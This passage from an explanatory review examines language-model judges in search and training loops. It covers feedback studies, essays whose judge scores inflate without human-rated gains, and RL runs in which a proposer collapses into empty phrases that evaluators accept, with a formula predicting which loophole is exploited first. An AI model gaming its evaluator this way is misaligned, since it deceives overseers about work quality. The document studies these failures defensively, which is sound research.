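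*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts these steps into a loop called MADE, which has no data metric. One agent splits an instruction into requirements, such as "is the chart a scatter plot?" A second agent, running on the small model GPT-4.1 nano, writes four candidates. The judge, running on the stronger GPT-4o, answers yes or no to each requirement and suggests improvements. A candidate's score is the share of requirements it meets. The loop keeps the best candidates, and the second agent revises them using the judge's suggestions, for up to three rounds.

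Zhao and colleagues tested MADE on four benchmarks. On DevAI, they compared it with three coding agents, the strongest of which was GPT-Pilot. On the other three benchmarks, they compared it with a single attempt by a language model.

| Benchmark | Measure | Baseline | MADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI (software development) | Requirements met, counting dependencies | 39.9% | 61.9% |
| InfoBench, hard set (instructions with many constraints) | Answers that meet every constraint | 72% | 95% |
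| BigGen (reasoning, planning and other abilities) | Average score from 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 |
| MatPlotBench (charts drawn by code) | Average score from 0 to 100 | 46.2 | 59.9 |

The three rounds of the loop account for about 13 of the 22 points gained on DevAI, since the best of MADE's first four candidates already met 48.5% of the requirements. During those rounds, the number of tasks that MADE solved completely fell from two to one out of 55, while GPT-Pilot solved three. These numbers are too small to show a real decline, but they are consistent with a score that gives equal credit for each additional requirement and none for completing a task.

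Zhao and colleagues also removed the judge's written suggestions and passed on only the score. The result on MatPlotBench fell from 59.9 to 54.3, so the suggestions seem to help. Their central claim is that splitting a vague instruction makes the judge's verdicts stable enough to guide a search. They did not test a version without the splitting, so the experiments don't isolate its effect.

On BigGen and MatPlotBench, the judge agent also graded the final results. MADE had spent up to three rounds producing work that this judge rated highly, so a high final score could reflect better work, a closer fit to the judge's preferences, or both. Zhao and colleagues report no human ratings that could distinguish between these explanations.

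The baseline figures on DevAI are identical to those from the automated evaluator in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. That evaluator judged that GPT-Pilot met 39.9% of the requirements, while Zhuge and colleagues' human experts judged that it met 29.0%. An evaluator that overcounts in the same way could also have inflated MADE's 61.9%.

Zhao and colleagues supported their judge's reliability by reporting that it gave similar scores when they increased its randomness or added noise to the charts. This shows that its scores are consistent. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) mentions an earlier study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of human raters. MADE's judge was also less consistent on poor candidates, which make up most of the candidates at the start of a search.

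### Checking the evaluator against experts

Researchers test whether an evaluator's verdicts match those of experts by having both judge the same candidates. They often summarise the agreement as a *rank correlation*, which is 1 if both rank the candidates in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

For *SimuVerity*, two engineers rated 30 simulations from 1 to 5 without knowing the evaluator's scores. The rank correlation between the evaluator's scores and the engineers' average rating was 0.94, while the correlation between the two engineers' ratings was 0.87. An evaluator can agree with the average more closely than the experts agree with each other because averaging cancels some of each expert's error.

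Twelve of the 30 candidates scored zero, which raises the correlation because complete failures are easy to separate from working models. Among the other 18, the correlation was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.94. That is still strong agreement, but the evaluator was made of expert-written tests, so we can learn little from it about language models as evaluators.

Agreement between people is also a useful standard for language-model judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Human annotators had an average kappa of 0.80 with one another, and 27 of 54 language models reached a level that the study classes as human-like or better.

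Even so, a judge that agrees with experts overall may be poor at choosing between candidates for the same task. Suppose experts give every falcon model a low score and every dugong model a high one because the falcon data are harder to fit, and an evaluator does the same. Their scores will correlate strongly overall. But a search for a falcon model involves choosing among twelve of them, and the evaluator may be unable to tell them apart.

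Landesberg measured this gap on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all the answers, but at 0.27 within a prompt, after he subtracted the average for that prompt. Choosing the answer that GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over random choice.

He then added an obviously bad answer to each prompt. The overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four answers. Rescaling the scores to match the reference values more closely didn't improve its choices either, because the order of the scores stayed almost the same.

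GPT-5.2 was the best of five other judges. Its correlation was 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and it achieved 69% of the possible improvement, so a better judge can reduce the problem considerably. But in a pilot where all four answers came from the same model, as they often do in a loop, the overall correlation was 0.70 and the improvement was only 2%. The pilot had just 24 prompts and used another language model's scores as the reference.

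The *SimuVerity* validation has the same limitation. All 30 candidates came from a single run that produced one simulation per task, so the engineers never rated two simulations of the same system. Their ratings can't show how well the evaluator would choose between close alternatives.

A loop adds another problem because it changes the kind of candidate the evaluator sees. Suppose experts validate an evaluator on 100 ordinary candidates, 20 good and 80 bad. It accepts 18 of the good ones and 4 of the bad ones, so it agrees with the experts on 94 candidates and has a false-positive rate of 5%.

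Now the loop discards everything the evaluator rejected, and the proposer writes 100 variations on the 22 survivors. If each variation is as good or as bad as its parent, about 18 of the new candidates are bad, all descended from the four that the evaluator wrongly accepted. If they also inherit whatever caused those errors, the evaluator will accept them all, and its false-positive rate on the new candidates will be 100%. This can happen without any change to the evaluator or any deliberate search for loopholes by the proposer. The original validation was accurate for the earlier population of candidates, but the loop has since replaced that population.

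Landesberg excludes repeated optimisation of this kind from his study. Covering it would require experts to rate candidates from the later rounds, including several for the same task, without seeing the evaluator's scores.

Experts who look closely at high-scoring candidates may also notice a requirement that nobody wrote down. Zhang and colleagues had experts inspect the diagrams of 31 simulations that scored at least 70. Eight were severely disordered, with overlapping blocks and hard-to-follow connections. The experts could tidy them without changing how the simulations worked. None of the tests had measured readability, so the scores would not have steered a search towards readable diagrams.

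## How written feedback changes later proposals, and when scores rise without quality

A score gives the proposer a single number. In written feedback, an evaluator can also locate a fault, explain its cause and suggest a change.

*AgenticSciML* (Jiang and Karniadakis, 2025) gives a good example of written feedback changing a later proposal. In its system, more than ten language-model agents design neural networks for problems in physics and engineering. One problem was to solve an equation on an L-shaped region, where the solution is hardest to get right near the inner corner. A critic agent pointed out that training points spread evenly over the region gave the network too little information about that corner. The agents then chose 30% of the points by a rule that favours the corner. A single error figure for the whole region would have given them no reason to make this change.

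Feedback of this kind can save many attempts. Suppose a program has 16 parts, one of them is faulty, and the proposer can change one part per attempt. If it learns only whether each attempt worked, it needs 8.5 attempts on average to find the faulty part. If the evaluator also suggests a part and is right three times out of four, the proposer can try that part first and then go through the others, which lowers the average to 3. But if the evaluator repeats the same suggestion every round and the proposer keeps following it, the search never finds the fault in the one case in four where the suggestion is wrong.

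### A system with separate proposers and critics

In AgenticSciML, the proposer and critic are usually different models. For the L-shaped region, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the proposer and GPT-5 Mini the critic. They debate each new design over a fixed number of rounds. At first the proposer only analyses the problem, while the critic looks for gaps in its reasoning. In the second-to-last round the proposer writes a plan, which the critic assesses, and in the last round it writes the final version without further criticism. A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, turns the plan into code. A human-approved test script then scores the result, so the critic can affect scores only by influencing the designs.

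On six problems, the best design from the search had an error between 10 and more than 11,000 times lower than the first design, which a single agent had written. Jiang and Karniadakis credit the agents' collaboration, their store of known techniques and the search itself. Their main comparison doesn't isolate the critic's contribution, because it is between one agent's single attempt and the whole system's best result. They report no run without the critic.

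The details suggest that much of the improvement came from selecting among designs. The largest gain came on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. The search produced seven revised designs for it, all after the debate, and four had larger errors than the first design. On the L-shaped region, the plan that the agents had debated included two extra terms to capture the behaviour at the corner, but a coding mistake kept both at zero. The design still won, with an error 927 times lower than that of the first design.

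### Text compared with a score alone

Measuring the effect of written feedback requires comparing two searches that differ only in the feedback. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) made this comparison for the design of drug-like molecules in *Feedback Descent*. In each round, a language model revised the best molecule so far. Software estimated how tightly the new molecule would bind to a target protein and combined this estimate with a measure of how drug-like the molecule was. The written feedback contained the molecule's chemical properties, the details of the binding estimate and comparisons with known compounds.

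In a second version, the model learned only whether the new molecule was better than the previous one. A third version sampled molecules without any feedback. In a fourth, the researchers shuffled the comments so that they belonged to other molecules. Higher scores are better:

| Feedback | Average over six proteins | ADRB1 | Average over the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 9.91 | 10.62 | 9.76 |
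| Better or worse only | 8.17 | 5.86 | 8.63 |
| None | 8.13 | 6.19 | 8.52 |
| Shuffled text | 7.81 | 6.60 | 8.05 |

Almost half of full text's advantage over the better-or-worse signal comes from one protein, ADRB1. Without that protein, an advantage of 1.1 points remains. Results for single proteins are noisy. On ADRB1, for example, shuffling half the comments gave a better result than shuffling a quarter.

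Shuffled comments led to worse results on average than no feedback, which suggests that the model acts on comments even when they are wrong. To test this more directly, Lee and colleagues showed a judge model a new molecule with the real feedback and a scrambled version of it, and asked which the molecule followed more closely. The judge chose the real feedback in 81% of 400 comparisons. When a proposer follows advice this closely, its proposals can improve or worsen depending on the quality of the advice.

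Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *optimize_anything*, also found a large benefit from giving the proposer diagnostic information, such as compiler errors, timing data, separate scores for parts of the task, or images of the result. On three kinds of task (writing prompts, packing circles and writing programs for graphics chips), searches with this information improved four to six times faster than searches with only a score, and reached better final results.

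In other experiments, the text made little difference. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, searched for better versions of the code that builds a language model's prompts and reads its answers. The proposer could normally inspect a detailed record of each run. When it received only scores, the average result fell from 0.611 to 0.604 and the safety score from 0.781 to 0.754. Mukherjee and Tanjim take this as proof that the records help, but each type of task had only 50 test examples, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

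Zeng and Luo (2026) make a more careful comparison in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* They had Claude Opus 5 adjust a small model that predicts how single mutations affect a protein. They replayed 36 existing datasets as if a laboratory were measuring 96 mutations at a time. Before each of the six rounds that followed the first, Opus 5 could change the small model's settings and the rule for choosing which mutations to measure next.

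In one version, Opus 5 received a full report that broke down the errors by position in the protein, type of amino acid and level of fitness, and showed whether the model's uncertainty estimates were reliable. In another, it received a single score. On hidden test data, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was about 0.53 in both versions. In a third version, Opus 5 gave advice only in the first of six rounds, and the results were about as good as with advice in every round. Zeng and Luo point out that their data are too noisy to show that the versions are equal.

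A separate search found better settings for 32 of the 36 datasets, so there was room for improvement. Opus 5 could also give useful advice. Its changes to the small model raised the correlation from about 0.54 to 0.57 when a fixed rule chose the measurements at random. Zeng and Luo did not test whether one round of advice would have been enough in that case.

The published examples of Opus 5's reasoning suggest why the full report added so little. Given reports on three different proteins, Opus 5 recommended essentially the same changes each time: constraining the model more strongly, averaging several linear models, training on ranks instead of raw values, and measuring a more varied set of mutations. This advice is sensible for almost anyone with 96 measurements and a great many input features, so Opus 5 may hardly have needed the report to give it.

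*The Critic Can Hurt* showed that guidance from a small model can make a search worse than random choice. In prompt writing, the benefits of feedback are also hard to attribute to its content. Researchers often compare written feedback to a gradient, the direction in which a numerical optimiser should move. According to *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), changes that would ruin a gradient-based method often have little effect on a search guided by written feedback. Some of the improvement may come from prompts that exploit how common each answer is.

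### Critiques that state an opinion

The feedback in most of these experiments came from measurements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested critiques that contained only a judge model's opinion. They gave language models math problems, programming problems and instructions to follow, with a limit of ten responses each. In one method, the model wrote ten responses separately and a judge picked the best. In the other, the model wrote one response and revised it up to nine times using the judge's critiques, and the judge then picked one of the versions.

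Zhou and colleagues compared the revised results with the better of two alternatives, the ten separate responses or a single response with no judge. The ratio of the revised results to that alternative was below 1 for all six judges that could write critiques, ranging from 0.941 to 0.996, so the critiques had no net benefit. The test was strict because the revisions had to beat the better alternative each time, and revisions guided by the best judge nearly matched it.

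The researchers also read more than 100 of the revisions. Some judges praised a wrong answer because it was easy to follow, so their feedback did not prompt the model to correct it. Others criticized minor points of style in a correct answer, and the model sometimes replaced it with a wrong one. The judges were open models from 2024 or earlier with 7 to 70 billion weights, so current models may write better critiques.

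Feedback seems to help most when it contains facts that the proposer couldn't have worked out. A compiler error or a binding estimate provides new information, but a judge's impression of an essay or a proof usually doesn't, because the proposer can read the same text. In the predator-prey search, "the model predicts too many prey after every peak in predators" would probably be more useful than "the equation could be more elegant", and the ecologist could check it against the data.

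### The essay-editing experiment

In most of these experiments, the final measure came from outside the loop, for example from hidden data or a docking program. But in many loops the evaluator's score is the only measure, and it can rise while the work gets worse. Pan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by having people grade the same essays that the evaluator graded.

The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. A language model acting as judge commented on each essay, and the same model acting as author rewrote it. Both roles used the same rubric, which had four items: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The judge scored each item from 1 to 10 and gave an overall score on the same scale. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original.

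Pan and colleagues ran the experiment once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. The judge and the author could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations. They used 23 essays for each combination, which produced 92 sequences of revisions per model.

The researchers then hired 23 people to grade the essays with the same rubric. All were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught humanities, and all had passed a trial with essays of known quality. Three of them graded each essay. No grader saw two versions from the same sequence, so none could reward an essay for improving on an earlier draft.

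With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. As the revisions continued, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off at a high value, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round.

The loop did improve the essays' grammar and punctuation, which both the judge and the humans scored steadily higher. Human scores for depth, details and style stopped rising after the first revision or fell in later ones, but the judge's scores did not show this plateau or decline.

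#### The same evaluator without the history

Pan and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5's scores were inflated simply because it couldn't grade essays. They gave the essays to a second judge that used the same model and rubric but saw one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts or comments, and had no influence on the revisions. This judge's scores stayed close to the human ones throughout. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade these essays about as well as the people did, and its scores became inflated only when it took part in the loop.

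Given this result, the inflated scores seem to depend on what else was in the judge's context. If the finished essays alone were enough to make GPT-3.5 overrate them, the second judge should have overrated them too. Pan and colleagues suspect that the two roles rely on the same shortcuts. That could make the revisions drift towards essays that both roles overrate, but it would not by itself explain the second judge's scores.

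The judge may be rewarding drafts for following its feedback. Suppose the feedback calls for more sensory detail, and the next draft adds the smell of coffee and the sound of rain. A judge that can see its earlier feedback may raise the score because the author followed it, while a reader who sees only the new draft may find it overwritten. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it would account for the difference between the two judges.

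#### How much history each role sees

The judge and author each saw either one or three earlier rounds, and the four combinations gave a less expected result. When both saw one round, the judge's scores rose clearly above the human scores. When both saw three, the gap was larger. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The amount of text can't explain this, because the mismatched combinations contained more history than the combination with one round each. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing context matters more than its length. They hypothesize that a shared history makes the two roles more alike, since the instructions that distinguish them become a smaller part of what the model reads.

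This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the second judge. A gap that isn't statistically significant may still exist, especially with only 23 essays in each combination. It is also unclear why one shared round would make the roles similar enough to inflate the scores, and why showing one of them two more rounds would prevent it.

#### What the experiment leaves open

The author and judge were always the same model, so the experiment can't show whether two different models would have avoided the problem. Essay quality is also partly a matter of taste, which leaves more room for disagreement than checking whether a program passes its tests.

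The effect was smaller with GPT-4. Its scores were above the human ones in the middle rounds, but the gap narrowed in the later rounds as the human scores rose, so the rise in GPT-4's scores was partly justified. The result suggests that stronger models have less of this problem, but two models are too few to establish it.

### Scores that drift over ten rounds

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar drift in translations, mathematical solutions and texts that had to include given words. They had models give themselves feedback and revise their own work for up to ten rounds, seeing only the latest version or the latest feedback at each step. Both roles therefore had equally short histories, as in the essay experiment's combination with one round of history for each role.

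One of their Yoruba sentences means roughly that the speaker now has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated this as four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. On a scale from 0 for a perfect translation to −25, both GPT-4 and a human rater gave the translation −11. GPT-4 then revised it twice, mostly by swapping words such as "currently" and "presently". The human rater still gave it −11, but GPT-4 now gave it 0.

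Xu and colleagues measured this *self-bias* as the average difference between a model's score for its own work and the true score. They usually estimated the true score automatically, by comparing each translation with a reference. For a smaller check, a graduate student graded 50 translations from the start and 50 from the end for each of three models:

| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
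|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's grades showed no measurable improvement in the translations from any of the three models.

Some of this growth may be due to selection. The system kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so scoring errors in a revision's favor tended to survive. Among eleven versions of equal quality with independent scoring errors, the highest score would overstate quality by about 1.59 standard deviations on average. An evaluator with no preference for its own writing would then seem to develop one. Selection can't explain the bias before the first revision, which was already large, and Xu and colleagues do not measure how much of the later increase it caused.

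The early rounds sometimes improved the texts. In the task where each text had to include about 30 required words, GPT-3.5 included them all in about 2% of cases at first and about 20% by the fifth round. After that the real gains levelled off, but the model still rated its own texts too highly. Xu and colleagues found that larger models and accurate outside feedback both reduced the bias, and that the outside feedback also improved the texts. Without such feedback, a loop with a fixed number of rounds may keep revising long after the work has stopped improving.

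### When the score is right but incomplete

A feedback loop can also do damage while the evaluator's score remains accurate. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment from the same year by another team, whose first author is also named Pan. A language model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement. As engagement increased, the tweets became more toxic. The team used simulated readers, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would have responded.

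In the essay experiment, the judge overestimated the quality it was supposed to measure. The tweets may really have become more engaging, but the goal did not account for toxicity. The predator-prey search could have either problem. An evaluator might rate an equation as interpretable when the ecologist can't make sense of it. Or the prediction error might fall while the equation depends on constants that no one can measure in the field. A more accurate interpretability score would help with the first problem, but the second needs a new requirement.

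### Evidence from newer models

The essay and translation experiments are more than two years old, and no one appears to have published a replication of the essay experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence covers related problems.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that rewrote a prompt to raise the scores a judge gave the prompt's outputs. The judge favoured explanations containing certain keywords, and the system changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of them. The scores went up, although the passage added nothing of substance. The paper compares this to the essay experiment, but here the system was searching for a better prompt rather than revising one text in a shared conversation.

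The judge in that project was also less reliable than it first seemed. Its developers adjusted it on 15 code repositories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

Something similar can happen in training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that in three of five runs, a model's approval of its own answers rose while their accuracy hardly changed. These findings don't show how much a current model's scores would drift in a shared context, so engineers who use one as both author and judge would have to measure the drift on their own task.

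### Scoring without the earlier advice

The essay experiment suggests that, as a precaution, the evaluator should score each candidate in a fresh context. It would receive the candidate, the requirement and any evidence it needs to check, such as the ecologist's list of measurable quantities, but not earlier drafts, scores or comments.

Suppose an evaluator tells the proposer to remove the saturation term from the prey equation, and the proposer does so in the next round. If the evaluator rereads its own note, it may raise the score because the proposer followed its advice. An evaluator with a fresh context has to judge the new equation against the ecologist's checks. Some loops make rereading a regular step. In one variant of the predator-prey search, the critic revised its previous note each round, and the digital-twin system of Holt and colleagues keeps a log of past feedback.

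That history can still help the proposer avoid repeating a change that has already failed. In the molecule experiment, Lee and colleagues compared their method, which keeps all earlier feedback, with TextGrad, an earlier system that works only from the latest molecule. After 1,000 steps, their method averaged 9.91 and TextGrad averaged 7.89. The two systems differ in other ways, so the history may not account for the whole gap.

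A loop can have both advantages if it separates scoring from advice. In one call, the evaluator scores a candidate without seeing any history, and the loop uses that score to decide which candidates to keep. In a second call, the evaluator can read the earlier rounds and write suggestions. For the 48 candidates in the predator-prey search, this would take at most 48 extra calls.

No one has shown that this arrangement stays reliable over a long search. The second judge in the essay experiment graded the drafts but never influenced them. If its scores had decided which drafts were kept, the drafts it overrated might gradually have replaced the others. A fresh context also can't correct a mistake the model makes every time, such as a consistent bias against saturation terms.

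Even in a loop that keeps its history, engineers can check for drift with a fresh evaluator that hasn't seen that history. They can save candidates from the first and last rounds, shuffle them, and have the fresh evaluator score them without round labels. If scores rose by two points inside the loop but the fresh scores did not rise, the later rounds probably added nothing. If both rose, the gain may be real, or the candidates may now contain something that raises even a fresh evaluator's scores without improving quality. To find out which, someone has to show the ecologist the same shuffled candidates.

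## When the evaluator's score becomes the training reward

When developers use the evaluator's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, wrong verdicts change the proposer's weights and so can affect every later task. Because the training algorithm uses only the score, it reinforces a meaningless answer just as it would a correct one if the evaluator accepts it.

### How a verdict changes the weights

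Much recent work uses a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The proposer writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage has a larger effect. Suppose the evaluator gives 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to one it rejects, and accepts a share q of eight answers. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of √(7(1−q)/(8q)):

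| Accepted answers out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

A reward has the most effect when few answers in a group receive it. Suppose a question is too hard for the proposer, which makes seven real but unsuccessful attempts and once writes an empty phrase. If the evaluator wrongly accepts only the phrase, the phrase gets an advantage of 2.47 and each real attempt gets −0.35. A single false positive therefore encourages the phrase and discourages trying to solve the problem. If the evaluator accepts all eight answers or none, every advantage is zero and the proposer learns nothing from the group.

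### A proposer that stopped answering

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that failed in this way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 30,000 questions that had reference answers. The evaluator, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, received the question, the reference answer and the proposer's response, and judged whether the response matched the reference. They used REINFORCE, an older algorithm related to GRPO, with four answers per question and a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

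During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. It answered 94% of them with only the same two-word heading, of the kind that introduces a line of reasoning. Most of the other replies were a one-sentence promise to solve the problem in steps. The evaluator judged about 90% of these replies correct.

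The researchers tested other evaluators with ten empty answers on five sets of questions to see how common the weakness was. Some answers were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the rest were openings such as the two-word heading, in several languages. The table shows the share of these answers that each evaluator accepted. The "highest" column gives the highest acceptance rate for a single empty answer on a single set of questions, and the last column gives the evaluator's agreement with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa.

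| Evaluator | Average false-positive rate | Highest | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

OpenAI's o1 averaged 6.0% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%, although Claude accepted a blank space on 58% of the problems in one mathematics set.

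Measuring the evaluator's agreement with people would not have revealed the risk of collapse. Qwen2.5-72B scored almost as well as GPT-4o on agreement, but accepted empty answers more than four times as often. The agreement figures came from a sample of ordinary attempts by an untrained model, and the proposer later stopped writing answers of that kind.

The larger Qwen evaluator also did worse than the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the one submitted. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 88% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on harder mathematics. The rate also fell on two sets of general reasoning problems, from 51% to 5% on one but only from 62% to 50% on the other. Evaluators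 often need the question on such problems to tell whether two answers are equivalent. Kumar and colleagues found that judges usually do better with more of the relevant material, but for arithmetic the reference answer already contained what the evaluator needed.

#### Retraining the evaluator

Master-RM-7B, the last evaluator in the table, is the researchers' own fix. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step answers to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. They added these first sentences to 160,000 ordinary examples of correct and incorrect answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test answers were among the added sentences, so the new evaluator had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases.

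The ordinary examples seem to account for most of the improvement. Multi-sub RM started from the same model and was trained only on those 160,000 examples, and its average rate had already fallen to 1.1%. Some of that drop may come from its different prompt. The fragments mainly lowered the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

All of these tests use a fixed list of answers. Zhao and colleagues report no new training run with the repaired evaluator, so they don't show whether a proposer would have found another answer that the evaluator accepts.

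### Which loophole the proposer finds

An evaluator may wrongly accept many kinds of answer, and a proposer can only learn the ones it happens to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a formula that developers can calculate before training. The *exposure* of a bad pattern is the number of rewarded answers it can expect per training step:

exposure = N × p × FPR

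N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the proposer's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the evaluator's false-positive rate for that pattern.

Suppose the proposer writes 256 answers per step, and 2% of them confidently claim to be correct without giving an answer. If the evaluator accepts 61% of these, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 rewarded bad answers per step. The same evaluator accepts 90% of answers that state that the result can be proved, but if the proposer writes these only 0.6% of the time, their exposure is about 1.4. The formula predicts that the proposer will exploit the confident claims first, even though the evaluator rejects a larger share of them.

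These figures closely follow one of the actual runs. The measured exposures were 3.3 and 1.35, and the proposer began to exploit the confident claim at step 60. The other pattern disappeared from its answers.

#### The experiment

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They considered 14 kinds of bad answer, including stray symbols, gibberish, instructions addressed to the grader, bare claims of correctness and openings with no reasoning after them. They measured how often each of seven evaluators accepted a typical example of each kind on 471 problems.

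Only 19 of the untrained proposer's 174,760 samples showed any of the 14 patterns, so even an evaluator that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the proposer on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the training examples, and the researchers rotated these rates across three versions of the proposer so that every pattern had every rate once. This let them change how often the proposer wrote a pattern without changing how often an evaluator accepted it.

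They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with the evaluator's verdict as the only reward. Of the 36 main runs, 24 paired each of four evaluators with each of the three versions of the proposer, on both hard and easy problems. Nine used three further evaluators on hard problems, and three used a proposer without the seeded patterns. Every ten steps, the researchers used a separate program to check whether 200 answers were correct. They measured the share of answers that showed a given pattern and that the evaluator wrongly accepted, and counted the pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row.

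The proposer exploited a pattern in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the pattern with the highest false-positive rate would have correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in 6 of those runs, and choosing the one the proposer wrote most often would have done so in 2.

Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate if the aim is only to separate the patterns that the proposer exploited from those it did not. In the 24 runs with the first four evaluators, exposure had an AUC of 0.974 on this task, and the false-positive rate alone had 0.937. A developer who knows only the false-positive rates can therefore identify the patterns likely to be exploited fairly well, but may pick the wrong one to fix first.

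Six more runs tested the formula more strictly. In each, the researchers seeded only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of its two factors gave opposite predictions. They recorded the predictions before training, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

#### Why a more accurate evaluator did worse

Two of the evaluators were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Verifier, a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to check mathematics. On the proposer's ordinary answers, the fine-tuned evaluator had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the original. But the proposer exploited the fine-tuned evaluator in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in only one.

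The false-positive rates explain the difference. The fine-tuned evaluator accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems and an empty opening on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Fine-tuning may not have caused this, because only the fine-tuned evaluator's prompt included the question. Zhao and colleagues found that including it can greatly increase false positives on mathematics. Either way, accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to which evaluator was safer to train against.

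#### Why exploitation needed hard problems

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the proposer had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

The advantage formula explains much of this. At the start of training, the vulnerable evaluators accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of about 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

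The comparison is even less favourable to a bad pattern once its rejections count too. Its average advantage is roughly

(FPR − q) / √(q(1−q))

where q is now the share of all answers that the evaluator accepts. For the confident claim, which this evaluator accepts 61% of the time, this gives about +0.98 when q is 0.21 and −0.06 when q is 0.64. On easy problems the proposer does slightly better by simply answering the question, so training gradually removes the pattern.

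Lyu and colleagues drew their hard and easy problems from partly different collections and did not train on both kinds from a single collection. Avoiding hard problems as a defence would hold back training anyway, since a proposer learns little from problems it already solves.

#### What happens after the first loophole

Exposure describes the proposer at the start, so it can't predict everything that follows. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the other pattern replaced the initial winner after 10, 20 or 130 further steps. Each time, the evaluator accepted the later pattern more often than the one it replaced.

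The average-advantage formula also explains this. Once the confident claim fills most of the answers, the evaluator's acceptance rate approaches 61%. A pattern accepted 50% of the time then has a negative advantage, while one accepted 90% of the time still has a positive advantage if the proposer still writes it occasionally. A pattern's frequency matters as much as its false-positive rate at the start, but the false-positive rate matters more later.

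#### How far the result extends

The study covers one small proposer, one type of problem and 14 patterns the researchers already knew about. In the main runs with seeding, the patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would include by accident. The three runs without seeding showed no exploitation.

The problem can also arise without seeded loopholes, as it did when Zhao and colleagues' proposer collapsed. The seeded experiment supports a claim about which loophole a proposer finds first, but it is much weaker evidence of how often proposers find one in ordinary training. A larger model might also find patterns that are not on the list.

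### Training on rubric scores

For tasks with no reference answer, such as setting out an ecologist's requirements for a model, developers train on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that the evaluator checks one by one. Bad answers to such tasks are harder to recognise than an empty phrase because they usually contain a real attempt.

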